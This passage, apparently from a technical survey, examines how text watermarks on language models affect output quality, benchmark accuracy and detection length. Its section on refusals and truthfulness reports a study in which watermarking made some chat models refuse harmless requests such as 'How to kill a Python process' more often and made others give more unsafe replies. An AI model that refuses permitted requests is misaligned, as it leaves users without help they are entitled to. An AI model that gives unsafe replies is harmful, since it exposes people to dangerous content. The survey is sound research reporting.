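The measured rise in perplexity also depends on the choice of prompts. In *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026), the same watermark on the same DeepSeek model raised perplexity by 22.6% on a tuning set of 200 prompts and by 12.8% on a test set of 1,000.

A more serious problem is that repetitive text gets a good score. Once a sentence has appeared several times, a language model assigns a high probability to another repetition, so each one lowers the text's perplexity. In an example from an appendix by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, OPT-1.3B continued a news item about the opening of a ski resort. The unwatermarked continuation described the terrain and the schedule and had a perplexity of 4.58. The watermarked one repeated a photo caption that begins "A rider heads down a slope on the opening day" and had a perplexity of 1.18.

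This makes Kirchenbauer and colleagues' results with beam search hard to interpret. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at each step and returns one that is highly probable overall. With eight beams and γ = 1/2, perplexity was 1.2 without a watermark and stayed there at δ = 10, a bias strong enough to exclude most red tokens. They concluded that beam search allows strong watermarking with very little increase in perplexity. But the repeated photo caption also scored about 1.2, so the unchanged perplexity is weak evidence that quality was unchanged.

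### Perplexity against other measures

In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) report perplexity alongside other measures "only because it is customary". Their watermark carries a message, such as a user's identifier, instead of a yes-or-no signal. They encode the message as a longer string of bits and assign one bit to each token. The key splits the vocabulary in half, the bit determines which half receives a bias of δ = 6, and the sampler picks the token with the highest resulting logit.

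Janas and colleagues generated about 7,000 texts of 200 tokens with Llama 2 7B in each condition and used Gemma 4 31B as the evaluator. Median perplexity rose from 4.22 to 9.58 with the watermark. The watermarked texts were also more varied, with a higher share of distinct words and word pairs and fewer repeated three-word sequences. Janas and colleagues argue that the watermark's bias caused both results by steering the model away from its most probable tokens, which makes the text less predictable and less repetitive. They also cite earlier work that found perplexity unreliable for judging quality, especially in short texts. Their objection to perplexity is reasonable, but greater variety doesn't prove quality either, because words chosen at random would also be highly varied.

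Te Lintelo and colleagues compared perplexity with task performance in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Their method trains three experts to favour a fixed green list, so the watermark remains in the model even if someone steals the weights. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the original models on the same texts for the same number of steps without a watermark. They tested all the models on mathematics, programming, following instructions, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

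They varied δ on eight models and plotted the results for two, OLMoE and DeepSeek. On both, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy more than the watermark did at δ = 3, the strength they chose, even though it raised perplexity less than the watermark did at any setting above δ = 1. Perplexity alone would therefore make fine-tuning look safer. Over all eight models, fine-tuning reduced average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the watermark, which raised perplexity by 14.0%. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy more on school mathematics (3.4 points, compared with 0.2 for the watermark), and the watermark reduced it more on programming (1.8 points, compared with 0.6).

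A likely reason is that fine-tuning on web text made the models write more like the web pages and forum answers in the perplexity test, while weakening other abilities. Perplexity can't measure the loss of a skill that the sampled texts do not use.

A method that raises perplexity more does not always lower accuracy more. On the DeepSeek model, te Lintelo and colleagues also tested a red-green watermark trained into the whole network and a third method that adds random noise to some of the model's weights. The red-green watermark raised perplexity by 34.2% and lowered accuracy by 4.8 points. The noise raised perplexity by 43.8% but lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points.

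The study still gives a good reason to use perplexity, which rose well before accuracy fell as the researchers increased δ. Accuracy on OLMoE and DeepSeek changed by at most 0.9 points up to δ = 4, and larger losses appeared only at δ = 6 and 8. Because perplexity was more sensitive, they chose δ by comparing detection with perplexity and reported accuracy as a second check. Perplexity is much more useful for comparing strengths of one watermark on one model than for comparing methods that alter the text in different ways. Even then, a sampler designed to keep perplexity low may do so by making the text more predictable.

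### Similarity to a reference text

Some tasks come with a reference answer. BLEU, common in translation, counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences appear in a human translation, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, common in summarising, mainly counts how much of a reference summary reappears in the output. Both take little compute and always give the same result for the same texts. Averaged over many texts, they can show the effect of a watermark that replaces expected words with unusual ones, as BLEU did for the stronger red-green list in the Romanian translation test.

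However, counting shared words is a crude test of meaning. Suppose the reference is "The treatment is safe for children". The output "The treatment is not safe for children" contains all six words of the reference, so the simplest form of ROUGE gives it perfect recall. "Kids can take the medicine without risk" means nearly the same as the reference but shares only the word "the" with it, so its recall is one in six.

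Embedding scores give credit for synonyms and paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. A score can compare a single embedding for each text or, like BERTScore, match each token with the most similar token in the other text and average the similarities. These scores can still fail to detect a wrong number or an added "not", because changing one word may barely affect the score of a long passage.

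For open-ended text, researchers sometimes use the model's unwatermarked reply as the reference, but a model that has many good replies to a prompt will rarely write the same one twice. Te Lintelo and colleagues measured similarity with a BERTScore scaled so that unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1. A paraphrase of a watermarked text scored 0.63 against its original, while two different texts that the model had written for the same prompt scored 0.13. Researchers therefore can't attribute a low similarity between a watermarked and an unwatermarked reply to the watermark unless they also compare two unwatermarked replies. The score is better suited to checking that a rewritten text has kept its meaning, which is how te Lintelo and colleagues used it.

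The same caution applies to measures of style. Guo, Smith and Uchendu tested four watermarks on OPT-1.3B and concluded that the watermarked text kept its meaning but departed from the model's usual style. A sentiment classifier labelled 47% of the original texts negative and 68% of those watermarked with SIR, which derives its bias from the meaning of the preceding text. Another scheme, designed to preserve the model's distribution, roughly doubled the number of adverbs.

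Their data suggest that chance or incidental settings explain some of these shifts. One of the four methods, EWD, changes only how the detector weights each token, so it should write text the same way as the red-green list. Yet the classifier labelled 27% of the red-green texts positive and 18% of the EWD texts. The watermarked text differed from the original by 823 word edits for the red-green list and 600 for EWD. If two methods with the same sampling rule differ this much, a similar gap between watermarked and original text is not strong evidence of a change in style.

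### Language models as judges

A language model can grade open-ended text without a reference, for relevance and coherence as well as wording. Singh and Zou (2023) were among the first to grade watermarked text this way, in *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking*. They had Llama-2-7B continue about 1,000 encyclopedia articles, news items and scientific abstracts with and without a red-green watermark (δ = 4, γ = 0.25). They then gave GPT-3.5-Turbo each pair in random order and had it score both texts on seven criteria and choose the better one.

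The judge picked the unwatermarked text in 67.4% of cases and the watermarked text in 25.5%, with the rest tied. The largest differences were in coherence, depth and the use of examples. Accuracy scores were equal in more than half of the pairs, though this may only mean that the judge could not check the facts. At δ = 2, the judge had much more trouble telling the texts apart.

Singh and Zou repeated the test with the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which uses a secret list of random numbers and preserves the distribution of a single reply when averaged over keys. The judge still chose the unwatermarked text 67.5% of the time and the watermarked text only 25.3%. They concluded that even a scheme designed to be distortion-free degrades text in practice.

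The experiment used one fixed key and a list of only 256 numbers, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. But the fixed key doesn't fully explain the result, since it should improve some texts and harm others. A consistent loss on three sets of prompts would require an unlucky key, a departure from the theorem's assumptions or some other difference in how the two sets of texts were generated. Repeating the test with several keys would help to distinguish these explanations.

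Singh and Zou also trained a small neural network to tell watermarked from unwatermarked texts by their embeddings. It was right 71% of the time for the red-green list and more than 80% of the time for the supposedly distortion-free scheme. This fits the theory well, because with a fixed key the network can learn the biases that key introduces, which would cancel out only over many keys. However, the test detects a difference in distribution, which could be harmless to readers.

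Piet and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in the same year. They used Llama-2-7B-chat to rate book summaries, stories and news articles on a 100-point scale, and found that a red-green list could watermark the same model's text with no noticeable loss of quality. In half of the texts, the watermark could be detected within about 60 tokens. They therefore argued that requiring watermarked output to be indistinguishable from the original is unnecessarily strict.

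The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Piet and colleagues searched for settings that combined good quality with easy detection, whereas Singh and Zou used a strong bias in their main test and found much less difference with a weaker one. The methods also differ in sensitivity, because a judge that compares two texts side by side can choose between them based on a slight difference, while separate ratings may give both the same score.

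Both groups tested whether their judges were reliable. Singh and Zou found that the GPT judges agreed with one another on 71% to 76.5% of pairs, but that Llama-2-7B-chat agreed with them on only about half. Two judges choosing independently with the overall frequencies above would agree on about 52% of pairs, so the smaller model's agreement with the GPT judges was hardly better than chance. Piet and colleagues defend the same small model because its average ratings closely tracked those of GPT-4 (R² = 0.96). Both findings can be true, because errors on individual texts tend to cancel in an average. Even if a judge's ratings correlate highly with GPT-4's across schemes of very different quality, it may miss a small loss from one weak watermark.

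Judges can also favour whichever text comes first. To address this, Schäfer and colleagues show GPT-4o-mini each pair twice, once in each order, and count a win only if it picks the same text both times. The net preference score is the number of wins for watermarked text minus the number for unwatermarked text, divided by the total number of pairs, including ties. Zero means no overall preference, and a negative score means an overall preference for unwatermarked text.

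They used both this score and perplexity to evaluate Llama-3.2-3B's 200-token continuations of web pages. The table lists seven of their twelve settings in order of median perplexity.

| Watermark | How it works | Median perplexity | Net preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID | tournament between candidate tokens | 6.68 | −0.002 |
| k-SemStamp | redraws sentences until their meaning falls in an allowed region | 8.00 | +0.088 |
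| DiPmark | shifts probability between tokens, preserving p on average | 9.15 | −0.047 |
| UnbiasedWM | reweights tokens in a random order, preserving p on average | 9.19 | −0.089 |
| SIR | bias depends on the meaning of the preceding text | 9.79 | −0.261 |
| Red-green list | bias for a random list of tokens | 10.46 | −0.113 |
| ATW | as SIR, but leaves predictable tokens alone | 11.10 | −0.048 |

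Across all twelve settings, perplexity and preference scores rank the watermarks in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.66, but they differ sharply on some watermarks. ATW has the worst perplexity but one of the better preference scores, while SIR has a lower perplexity than ATW but the worst preference score.

If SynthID, DiPmark and UnbiasedWM had all preserved the model's distribution over texts, their perplexities would have differed only by chance. The gap between 6.68 and about 9.2 is too large for that, so at least one of them changed the distribution in practice. SynthID also has a mode that does not preserve p, and repeated contexts can undermine the guarantee for all three. SynthID's preference score of −0.002 is consistent with no loss of quality, but it varied by about 0.06 in either direction between runs.

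Requiring the same verdict in both orders removes a known bias, but it also turns many close decisions into ties and pulls the score towards zero. A score of −0.05 could mean that almost every pair was a tie, or that the judge preferred the unwatermarked text in 50% of pairs and the watermarked text in 45%. Readers need the tie rate to tell these apart.

The result also depends on what the judge has to assess. Janas and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B which of two product reviews or social media posts was more believable as human writing. For 200-token texts, it chose the watermarked version 53.7% of the time and the unwatermarked one 43.4%. They suggest that the watermark's less predictable phrasing sounded slightly less like AI. However, the watermarked text came from greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit after the bias, while the unwatermarked text came from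 random sampling at a temperature of 0.6. The preference may therefore reflect the decoding method rather than the watermark. It also can't be compared directly with the doubled perplexity, which they measured on a different model and different prompts.

Believable text can also be inaccurate. In one of the paper's randomly selected watermarked samples, a continuation of an encyclopedia article, the blues singer Lead Belly writes a song in the 1860s, before he was born. Llama 2 can invent facts without a watermark too, so researchers need questions with answers they can check to find out whether a watermark makes such errors more common.

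## What tests on tasks and with people have found

Researchers have tested whether a watermark makes a model less useful by asking people to rate its replies and by giving it tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that has to run. These tests are more direct than measuring perplexity or using a language model as a judge, neither of which settles the question.

### Ratings from users and annotators

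Dathathri and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on Google's Gemini chatbot. They sent a random fraction of queries to a model watermarked with SynthID-Text and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. They used the mode that, averaged over keys, preserves the distribution of a single reply. Across about 20 million replies, users' thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and their thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

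Both rates are shares of the ratings received, so the precision of the result depends on how many replies users rated, which the main article doesn't give. If users rated 1% of the replies and 70% of the ratings were positive, each group would have about 100,000 ratings, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±0.4 percentage points. That would still rule out any loss of quality that users often notice.

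Users can't rate problems they don't notice, though. They may give a thumbs-up to a false statement that sounds right, or to dangerous instructions if they wanted them. Code may fail only after the user has rated it. Each user also sees just one reply, so nobody would notice if different users were getting the same answer. The average can also hide a loss in one kind of task. If 1% of the ratings concerned code and the watermark turned 5 in every 100 of those from positive to negative, the overall thumbs-up rate would fall by only 0.05 percentage points.

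Dathathri and colleagues also had raters compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B-IT side by side. The 3,000 questions came from ELI5, a collection of requests for plain explanations. The raters showed no significant preference in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

*TextSeal*, in which Meta researchers study a two-key version of the Gumbel scheme, includes a similar test in five languages. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 6,000 questions with and without the watermark, and three annotators compared each pair of answers. The majority preferred the watermarked answer in 643 pairs and the unwatermarked one in 620. The other 4,737 counted as ties. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector identified 63.3% of the watermarked answers.

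A test may find no significant difference only because it was too small. The Meta researchers therefore added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, here 5 percentage points. The answers passed overall and in every language except Arabic, which narrowly failed. This margin is generous when only 21% of pairs had a winner, because a gap of 5 points could mean that annotators preferred the unwatermarked answer in 13% of pairs and the watermarked one in 8%. But the overall 90% confidence interval is well within the margin, running from 0.6 points in favour of the unwatermarked answers to 1.4 points in favour of the watermarked ones. The ties are slightly weaker evidence than they look, since in 706 of them the three annotators gave three different verdicts.

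The watermarked model also generated 16% more reasoning tokens before answering. The researchers think this is probably chance, but the increase appeared in all five languages. If it is real, watermarking adds computing time, which preference ratings don't measure.

### Early task benchmarks

Early tests on tasks with known answers gave worse results. In *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023) tested three watermarks that, like the red-green list, raise the probability of a pseudorandom subset of tokens. At settings they considered realistic, performance fell by 10–20% on average in classification, by about 7% on multiple-choice questions, by 10–15% in short answers and by 5–15% in longer texts such as translations. In the worst case, classification performance fell by 100%.

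Classification is vulnerable because a single token can be the whole answer. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. If the right label is red and the wrong one green, a bias of δ = 2 cuts the right label's probability to 0.55. With a one-token hash window, the colours depend only on the prompt's last token, which may be the same for every question. An unlucky key could then lower accuracy on the whole task, and this may explain the worst cases.

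A weak watermark does little damage to the text but is also hard to detect, so tests at arbitrary settings can't show which scheme is better. WaterBench, a set of nine language tasks that Tu and colleagues published in 2024, therefore fixes the watermark's strength before comparing task scores. In *WaterSearch* (2025), Lin, Shao and colleagues set the detection rate to about 95%, added a tenth task and tested four red-green schemes on three 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives some of their results for Llama2-7B-Chat; higher scores are better.

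| Task | Hard red list | Soft red list |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (KoLA) | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Short answers from long documents (HotpotQA) | 4.9 | 14.4 |
| Summaries of news (Multi-News) | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| Code completion (LCC) | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Code completion (RepoBench-P) | 25.9 | 22.2 |
| Mean of all ten tasks | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Detection rate | 95.6% | 95.3% |

The soft list scores almost three times as high as the hard list on short answers, but the hard list scores higher on code completion and news summaries, and their mean scores are equal. The scores compare the watermarks only with each other, so they don't show how much either one lowered the original model's performance.

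Lin and colleagues' own method generates each passage five times, once without a watermark and four times with different seeds. It keeps the version with the best combination of similarity to the unwatermarked text and share of green tokens. This raised the soft list's mean from 11.8 to 16.1, with a detection rate of 97.6%. Factual recall rose only from 1.7 to 2.4.

### When a few tokens decide the result

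*TextSeal* reports a much smaller effect on a newer and larger model. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-27B on 12 benchmarks with up to 3,000 tokens of reasoning per question. The scheme has no bias to adjust, so they used temperature to vary the watermark's strength. Each cell gives accuracy in percent without the watermark, then with it.

| Tasks | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 benchmarks) | 71.7 → 72.3 | 70.1 → 70.4 |
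| Knowledge (3 benchmarks) | 38.5 → 39.2 | 34.9 → 36.0 |
| of which factual recall (SimpleQA) | 15.8 → 16.0 | 15.5 → 13.7 |
| Common sense (4 benchmarks) | 92.4 → 92.6 | 92.2 → 91.8 |
| Code (2 benchmarks) | 73.6 → 71.2 | 73.7 → 71.5 |
| of which HumanEval | 97.0 → 93.3 | 98.2 → 94.5 |
| All 12 | 70.6 → 70.6 | 69.3 → 69.1 |

The overall average hardly changes, but the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, drops by 3.7 points, or six programs, at both temperatures. Every program that failed only with the watermark did so because it used the Python type name List without importing it. The researchers describe this as a formatting omission rather than a failure of reasoning. That describes the model's ability fairly, but someone who runs the program still gets an error.

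Such losses are hard to see in an average over tokens, because a few wrong tokens can break a whole program. Suppose a program has 200 tokens, and at ten of them the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01. If the other tokens don't matter, the program works with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. A red-green list with δ = 2 and γ = 1/2 lowers the right token's probability to 0.93 when that token is red and the wrong one is green. Averaged over all colourings, the right token's probability is 0.977, so the program works only 79% of the time. Yet the watermark adds only about one wrong token per 1,600 tokens, which would barely affect perplexity.

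Positions where one token dominates are common in other writing too. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) found that Llama and Mistral models doing routine tasks gave a single token at least half of the probability more than 90% of the time. Such positions are hard to watermark, but the model can still choose a wrong token there.

The Gumbel scheme shouldn't make missing imports more common on average across keys, but a fixed key can. Answers to programming problems often open with the same few tokens, and the scheme hashes only the last three tokens, so its scores for the next token are the same across those problems. A key whose scores favour starting with the function definition would therefore remove the import line from many programs.

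The researchers' repeat runs fit this explanation. Over five keys, accuracy on HumanEval averaged 97.6% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, compared with 97.1% and 0.9 points over five unwatermarked runs. One key at 93.3% and four at about 98.7% would produce this mean and standard deviation. When the sampler switched the watermark off at repeated contexts, the standard deviation fell to 0.7 points. The researchers conclude that the watermark causes no systematic loss, and over many keys that seems right, but a provider that keeps one key for months could have one that lowers accuracy.

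### How small a drop a benchmark can reveal

Six programs out of 164 is also a small enough difference that chance could explain it. Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, and researchers compare it with a watermarked model on 1,000 other questions of the same kind. The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 points.

The true drop must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.7 points, for an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level. Finding a one-point drop with the same probability would take about 33,000 questions for each model.

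Giving both models the same questions reduces the uncertainty, because only questions on which their results differ add to it. If the results differ on a share d of n questions, the standard error is about √(d/n). With d = 10%, a benchmark of 1,000 questions can reveal a drop of 2.8 points, and finding a one-point drop takes about 7,800 questions. The table applies both calculations to some common benchmarks. Park, Park and colleagues used MBPP+ and the GSM8K test set in *WaterMod* to measure a watermark's effect on code and mathematics.

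| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest drop, different questions | Smallest drop, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 14.2 points | 6.9 points |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 9.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Benchmark of 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.7 points | 2.8 points |
| GSM8K test set | 1,319 | 5.0 points | 2.4 points |

The third column assumes 70% accuracy, and the fourth assumes that results differ on 10% of questions. Smaller drops are detectable for a model that gets nearly every question right. A benchmark of this size can show "no significant difference" even if accuracy falls by two or three points, a loss that would matter to a company choosing between models.

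The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but they may not be when they all share a single key, as the missing import lines suggest. Adding more questions doesn't average out the effect of an unlucky key, so researchers need to repeat the test with several keys.

### Rewriting books and code

A language model can also add a watermark to an existing text by rephrasing it. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) found that this worked well on passages of about 200 tokens from Dickens's novels, which a model can reword in many ways. In one example, Llama-3.2-3B rewrote part of *A Christmas Carol* with the Gumbel scheme. The p-value for detecting the watermark was 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the rewrite's embedding similarity to the original was 0.90.

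Fernandez and colleagues say that this rewrite keeps the tone, structure and facts of the original. But it leaves "a crumb of cheese" out of Scrooge's list of foods and turns his pun, "more of gravy than of grave", into "more of gristle than of flesh". The high similarity score reflects neither loss. The results on books also exclude rewrites more than 25% longer or shorter than the original, so they leave out some failures.

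Code is a stricter test, because a program either passes its unit tests or doesn't. Fernandez and colleagues had models rewrite 1,138 working programs from HumanEval and MBPP, again with the Gumbel scheme. Each cell below gives the share of rewritten programs that still passed, then the share of those that the detector caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.2 | Temperature 1.4 |
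|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 81%, 1% | 73%, 5% | 53%, 13% |
| Llama 8B | 92%, 3% | 89%, 11% | 71%, 29% |
| Llama 70B | 92%, 0% | 92%, 0% | 90%, 0% |

None of the watermarks tested combined a high pass rate with a high detection rate. As detection improved, the number of working programs fell faster with the red-green list than with the Gumbel scheme. The largest model preserved the most working programs, but it usually gave one choice of next word such a high probability that the watermark was almost undetectable.

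A high temperature makes mistakes more likely even without a watermark, so the watermark did not cause all of the broken programs. The table doesn't show how many it did cause, because it has no unwatermarked rewrites at the same temperatures. Counting only working programs in the detection rate was sensible, because broken programs often end in repeated text, which inflates the detector's score. For a 1B model at temperature 1.4, the detector caught 72% of all rewrites but only 29% of those that worked.

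Aaronson hoped that free choices in code, such as variable names, would add up over a whole program. This happened on a small scale in one rewrite, where the model renamed the variables in a short function and the p-value fell to 0.003. That is still too high to flag the function at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The programs averaged only 80 tokens in MBPP and 180 in HumanEval, so these results provide little evidence about long programs.

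### Refusals and truthfulness

A watermark might also change how a model behaves when it should refuse a request or admit ignorance. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested the red-green list and the Gumbel scheme on four chat models with up to 8 billion parameters, at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini graded the models' answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Both watermarks lowered all four models' scores, the red-green list more than the Gumbel scheme. Among three larger models, Mistral-Small-24B became much less truthful, but Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B hardly changed.

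Verma and colleagues also used 3,819 prompts meant to elicit harmful replies and 680 harmless ones that look dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process". The effect of the watermarks depended on the model. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests, by 7.0% with the red-green list and 9.1% with the Gumbel scheme, and gave more unsafe replies, by 1.2% and 3.9%. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe replies, but only because it had become more cautious in general. Its refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2% and 43.5%, which a count of unsafe replies alone would have missed.

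The size of these effects is uncertain. Without a watermark, Phi-3-Mini refused about 100 of the harmless requests. If the percentages are relative to that number, it refused only about 14 more with the red-green list, a difference that could be due to chance.

Verma and colleagues suggest that the Gumbel scheme changes the course of each reply by restricting the randomness of sampling. But as in Singh and Zou's test, a fixed key could explain a consistent shift only if the same scores also recurred across prompts.

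This probably happens at the start of a reply. Chat software inserts the same few tokens before every reply, so with a short hash window the first word gets the same scores whatever the user asked. That word often decides whether the model refuses. Suppose the choice is between "I", which begins a refusal and has a score of 0.6, and "Sure", which has a score of 0.9. Under the Gumbel rule, the model then refuses only if the probability of "I" is above 83%. Under another key, it might refuse when that probability is 20%. If this explanation is right, changing the key could turn a more permissive model into a more cautious one.

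As a remedy, Verma and colleagues propose generating several watermarked replies and returning the one that a reward model, trained to predict human preferences, scores highest. With four candidates, all four models were about as truthful as they were without a watermark, or more so, and unsafe replies became less common. Choosing the reply with the lowest perplexity instead gave no consistent improvement.

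They explain the gain with a simple model in which rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The better of two replies scores σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, above the average, and the best of four scores about 1.03σ above it. Two candidates therefore make up for any average loss below 0.56σ, using extra computation. But this compares a watermarked model that gets two attempts with an original model that gets only one. The original model would gain about as much from a second attempt, and the gap would return.

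For the Gumbel scheme, the remedy also requires changing the watermark, because the scheme gives only one reply per key. Verma and colleagues treat the sums of log-probability and Gumbel noise as logits and draw a token at random, instead of picking the token with the largest sum. This no longer preserves the model's token probabilities on average. With two tokens, for example, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.816.

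### Detection rates behind the scores

Most of these tests can't be used to rank schemes, because their detection rates and false positive rates differ too much.

| Test | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dathathri and colleagues, Gemini ratings | not given in the main article | not given in the main article |
| *TextSeal*, annotators | 63.3% | 0.1% |
| Lin and colleagues, four red-green schemes | 93–97% | 0.1–3.1% |
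| Verma and colleagues, single replies | 90–99.8% | 4.4–10.1% |
| Fernandez and colleagues, working programs in the table above | 0–29% | 0.1% |

A high detection rate is of little use if the false positive rate is also high. Verma and colleagues' detector caught 90% of texts watermarked with the red-green list on Phi-3-Mini, but it also flagged 10% of unwatermarked ones. If the detector's scores roughly follow normal distributions with equal spread, lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce detection to about 29%. Verma and colleagues measured detection on a separate set of conversation prompts, so these rates may not hold for the answers they graded for truthfulness and safety.

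Two watermarking schemes can be compared without equal detection rates if one is both easier to detect and less harmful to the output. On LLaMA-8B, both schemes had a false positive rate of 5.9%, but the detector missed 6.5% of red-green texts and 2.5% of Gumbel texts. The red-green scheme also reduced truthfulness more, so the Gumbel scheme was better on both measures. On Phi-3-Mini, however, the Gumbel scheme was easier to detect but caused more unnecessary refusals. To tell which scheme is better for that model, researchers would have to strengthen the red-green scheme until the detector caught both equally often, and then count the refusals again.

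## Entropy as a measure of how detectable a watermark can be

Detection rates vary between tests partly because the model has more choice in what to write in some texts than in others. The same watermark may be easy to detect in a short story but almost absent from a program. Researchers often use entropy, which measures this choice, as a proxy for how easily a detector could recognise watermarked text. A theorem supports this use for distortion-free watermarks.

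### The minimum length

Suppose a sampler preserves p at each token, averaged over fresh scores, and a detector keeps both α and β at or below η. Lattimore proves that the text must then have at least

T ≥ ln(1/(4η)) / h

tokens, where h is the average entropy per token.

The proof considers a text together with its scores, and compares the case where the model picks tokens independently of the scores with the case where the watermarking sampler uses the scores to pick them. Let D be the KL divergence of the watermarked case from the unwatermarked one. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, α + β is at least ½·e^(−D) for every test. Since α + β is at most 2η, D is at least ln(1/(4η)).

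D is a sum over tokens. Because the sampler preserves p on average, the only difference between the two cases is that the watermark makes tokens and scores depend on each other. Each token therefore contributes the mutual information between token and scores, which is the token's entropy minus the entropy that remains once the scores are known. The remaining entropy can't be negative, so a token contributes at most H(p), and D is at most h·T. Combining the two limits on D gives the result.

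For error rates of 1%, the numerator is ln 25 ≈ 3.2. A detector therefore needs at least 32 tokens of text with an average entropy of 0.1 nats per token, and at least 322 tokens if the average is 0.01 nats, even if it knows the model and the prompt.

Identifying which user generated a text requires more text than detecting a watermark. If a provider assigns each of N users a different distortion-free watermark, *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) puts the required length on the order of (ln N + ln(1/f))/h tokens, where each innocent user is falsely accused with probability at most f/N. With a million users and f = 1%, the numerator is 18.4. Without the ln N term it would be 4.6, so identifying the user takes about four times as much text.

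### From 1/entropy² to almost 1/entropy

Aaronson's detector for the Gumbel scheme needs far more text than this minimum when entropy is low. The detector sums ln(1/(1 − U)) over the tokens. Each term has mean 1 without a watermark, and mean 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n when the watermarking sampler picks a token of probability 1/n, so less probable tokens provide more evidence.

In *TRACE*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the mean is at least 1 + H(p)/2. When the token is certain, both sides equal 1. As its probability p(x) falls, the mean rises faster than ½·ln(1/p(x)), and the average of ln(1/p(x)) over the tokens is the entropy H(p). They believed the bound was new, but *TextSeal*, published two months earlier, includes a stronger one, with π²/6 − 1 ≈ 0.645 in place of ½, and credits it to work from 2023. The mean's increase above 1 also can't exceed H(p), because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is never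 more than 1 + ln n. Entropy therefore predicts this detector's average signal quite well.

Noise makes this detector need far more tokens than the theoretical minimum. Over T tokens with entropy of h nats per token, the signal is at least 0.645·h·T, while the standard deviation of the sum is about √T. Error rates of 1% require a signal of about 4.65 standard deviations, and therefore roughly 52/h² tokens. At 0.1 nats per token, that is 5,200 tokens, compared with a minimum of 32. Halving the entropy quadruples the length this detector needs but only doubles the minimum.

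Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that detection could come much closer to the minimum. They assume that every token comes independently from the same distribution. The shortest sufficient text then has a length on the order of

(ln(1/h)/h)·(ln(1/α) + ln(1/β)),

leaving aside a factor that depends on the size of the vocabulary.

To see where the extra logarithm comes from, suppose every token is drawn from p = (0.999, 0.001). A text of T tokens contains only the common token with probability 0.999^T. Anyone could write that text without the key, so the detector may flag it under at most a fraction α of keys, where α is the allowed false-positive rate. The miss rate is therefore at least 0.999^T − α, and keeping both error rates at or below 1% requires at least 3,910 tokens. In general, the length must be on the order of 1/r, where r is the probability of the rare token. The entropy h is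 roughly r·ln(1/r), so 1/r is close to ln(1/h)/h.

Huang and colleagues prove that a watermark with a model-free detector can achieve this rate, but they don't construct one. In their experiment they used a detector that knows the model and the prompt, and compared it with published results for Llama-2-7B-chat. The table gives the average number of tokens needed for detection at a false positive rate of 2%.

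| Scheme | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green list | 65 | 63 | 77 | 136 |
| Gumbel scheme | impossible | 890 | 190 | 93 |
| Huang and colleagues, model known | impossible | 60.5 | 24 | 15 |

Entropy limits a watermark only to the extent that the watermark preserves the model's distribution. At temperature 0 the model always picks its most probable token, so the entropy is zero and no distortion-free watermark can work. The red-green list still works because it changes which token is most probable. It even needs fewer tokens for detection at low temperatures, perhaps because dividing the logits by a small temperature also magnifies the bias δ.

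### Two texts with the same entropy

Average entropy also doesn't show how the entropy is spread over the text. An imaginary "steady" source chooses every token from two options with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001. An imaginary "coin-flip" source is fully predictable except at 1.14% of tokens, where two options are equally likely. Both have an average entropy of 0.0079 nats per token, so Lattimore's theorem gives both the same minimum of 407 tokens for error rates of 1%.

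The next table shows how the required lengths scale for two detectors of the Gumbel scheme. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so the lengths are useful only for comparison with each other.

| Detector | Steady source | Coin-flip source |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Lattimore's | 1,000 | 7,700 |
| Lattimore's, knowing where the choices occur | 1,000 | 88 |

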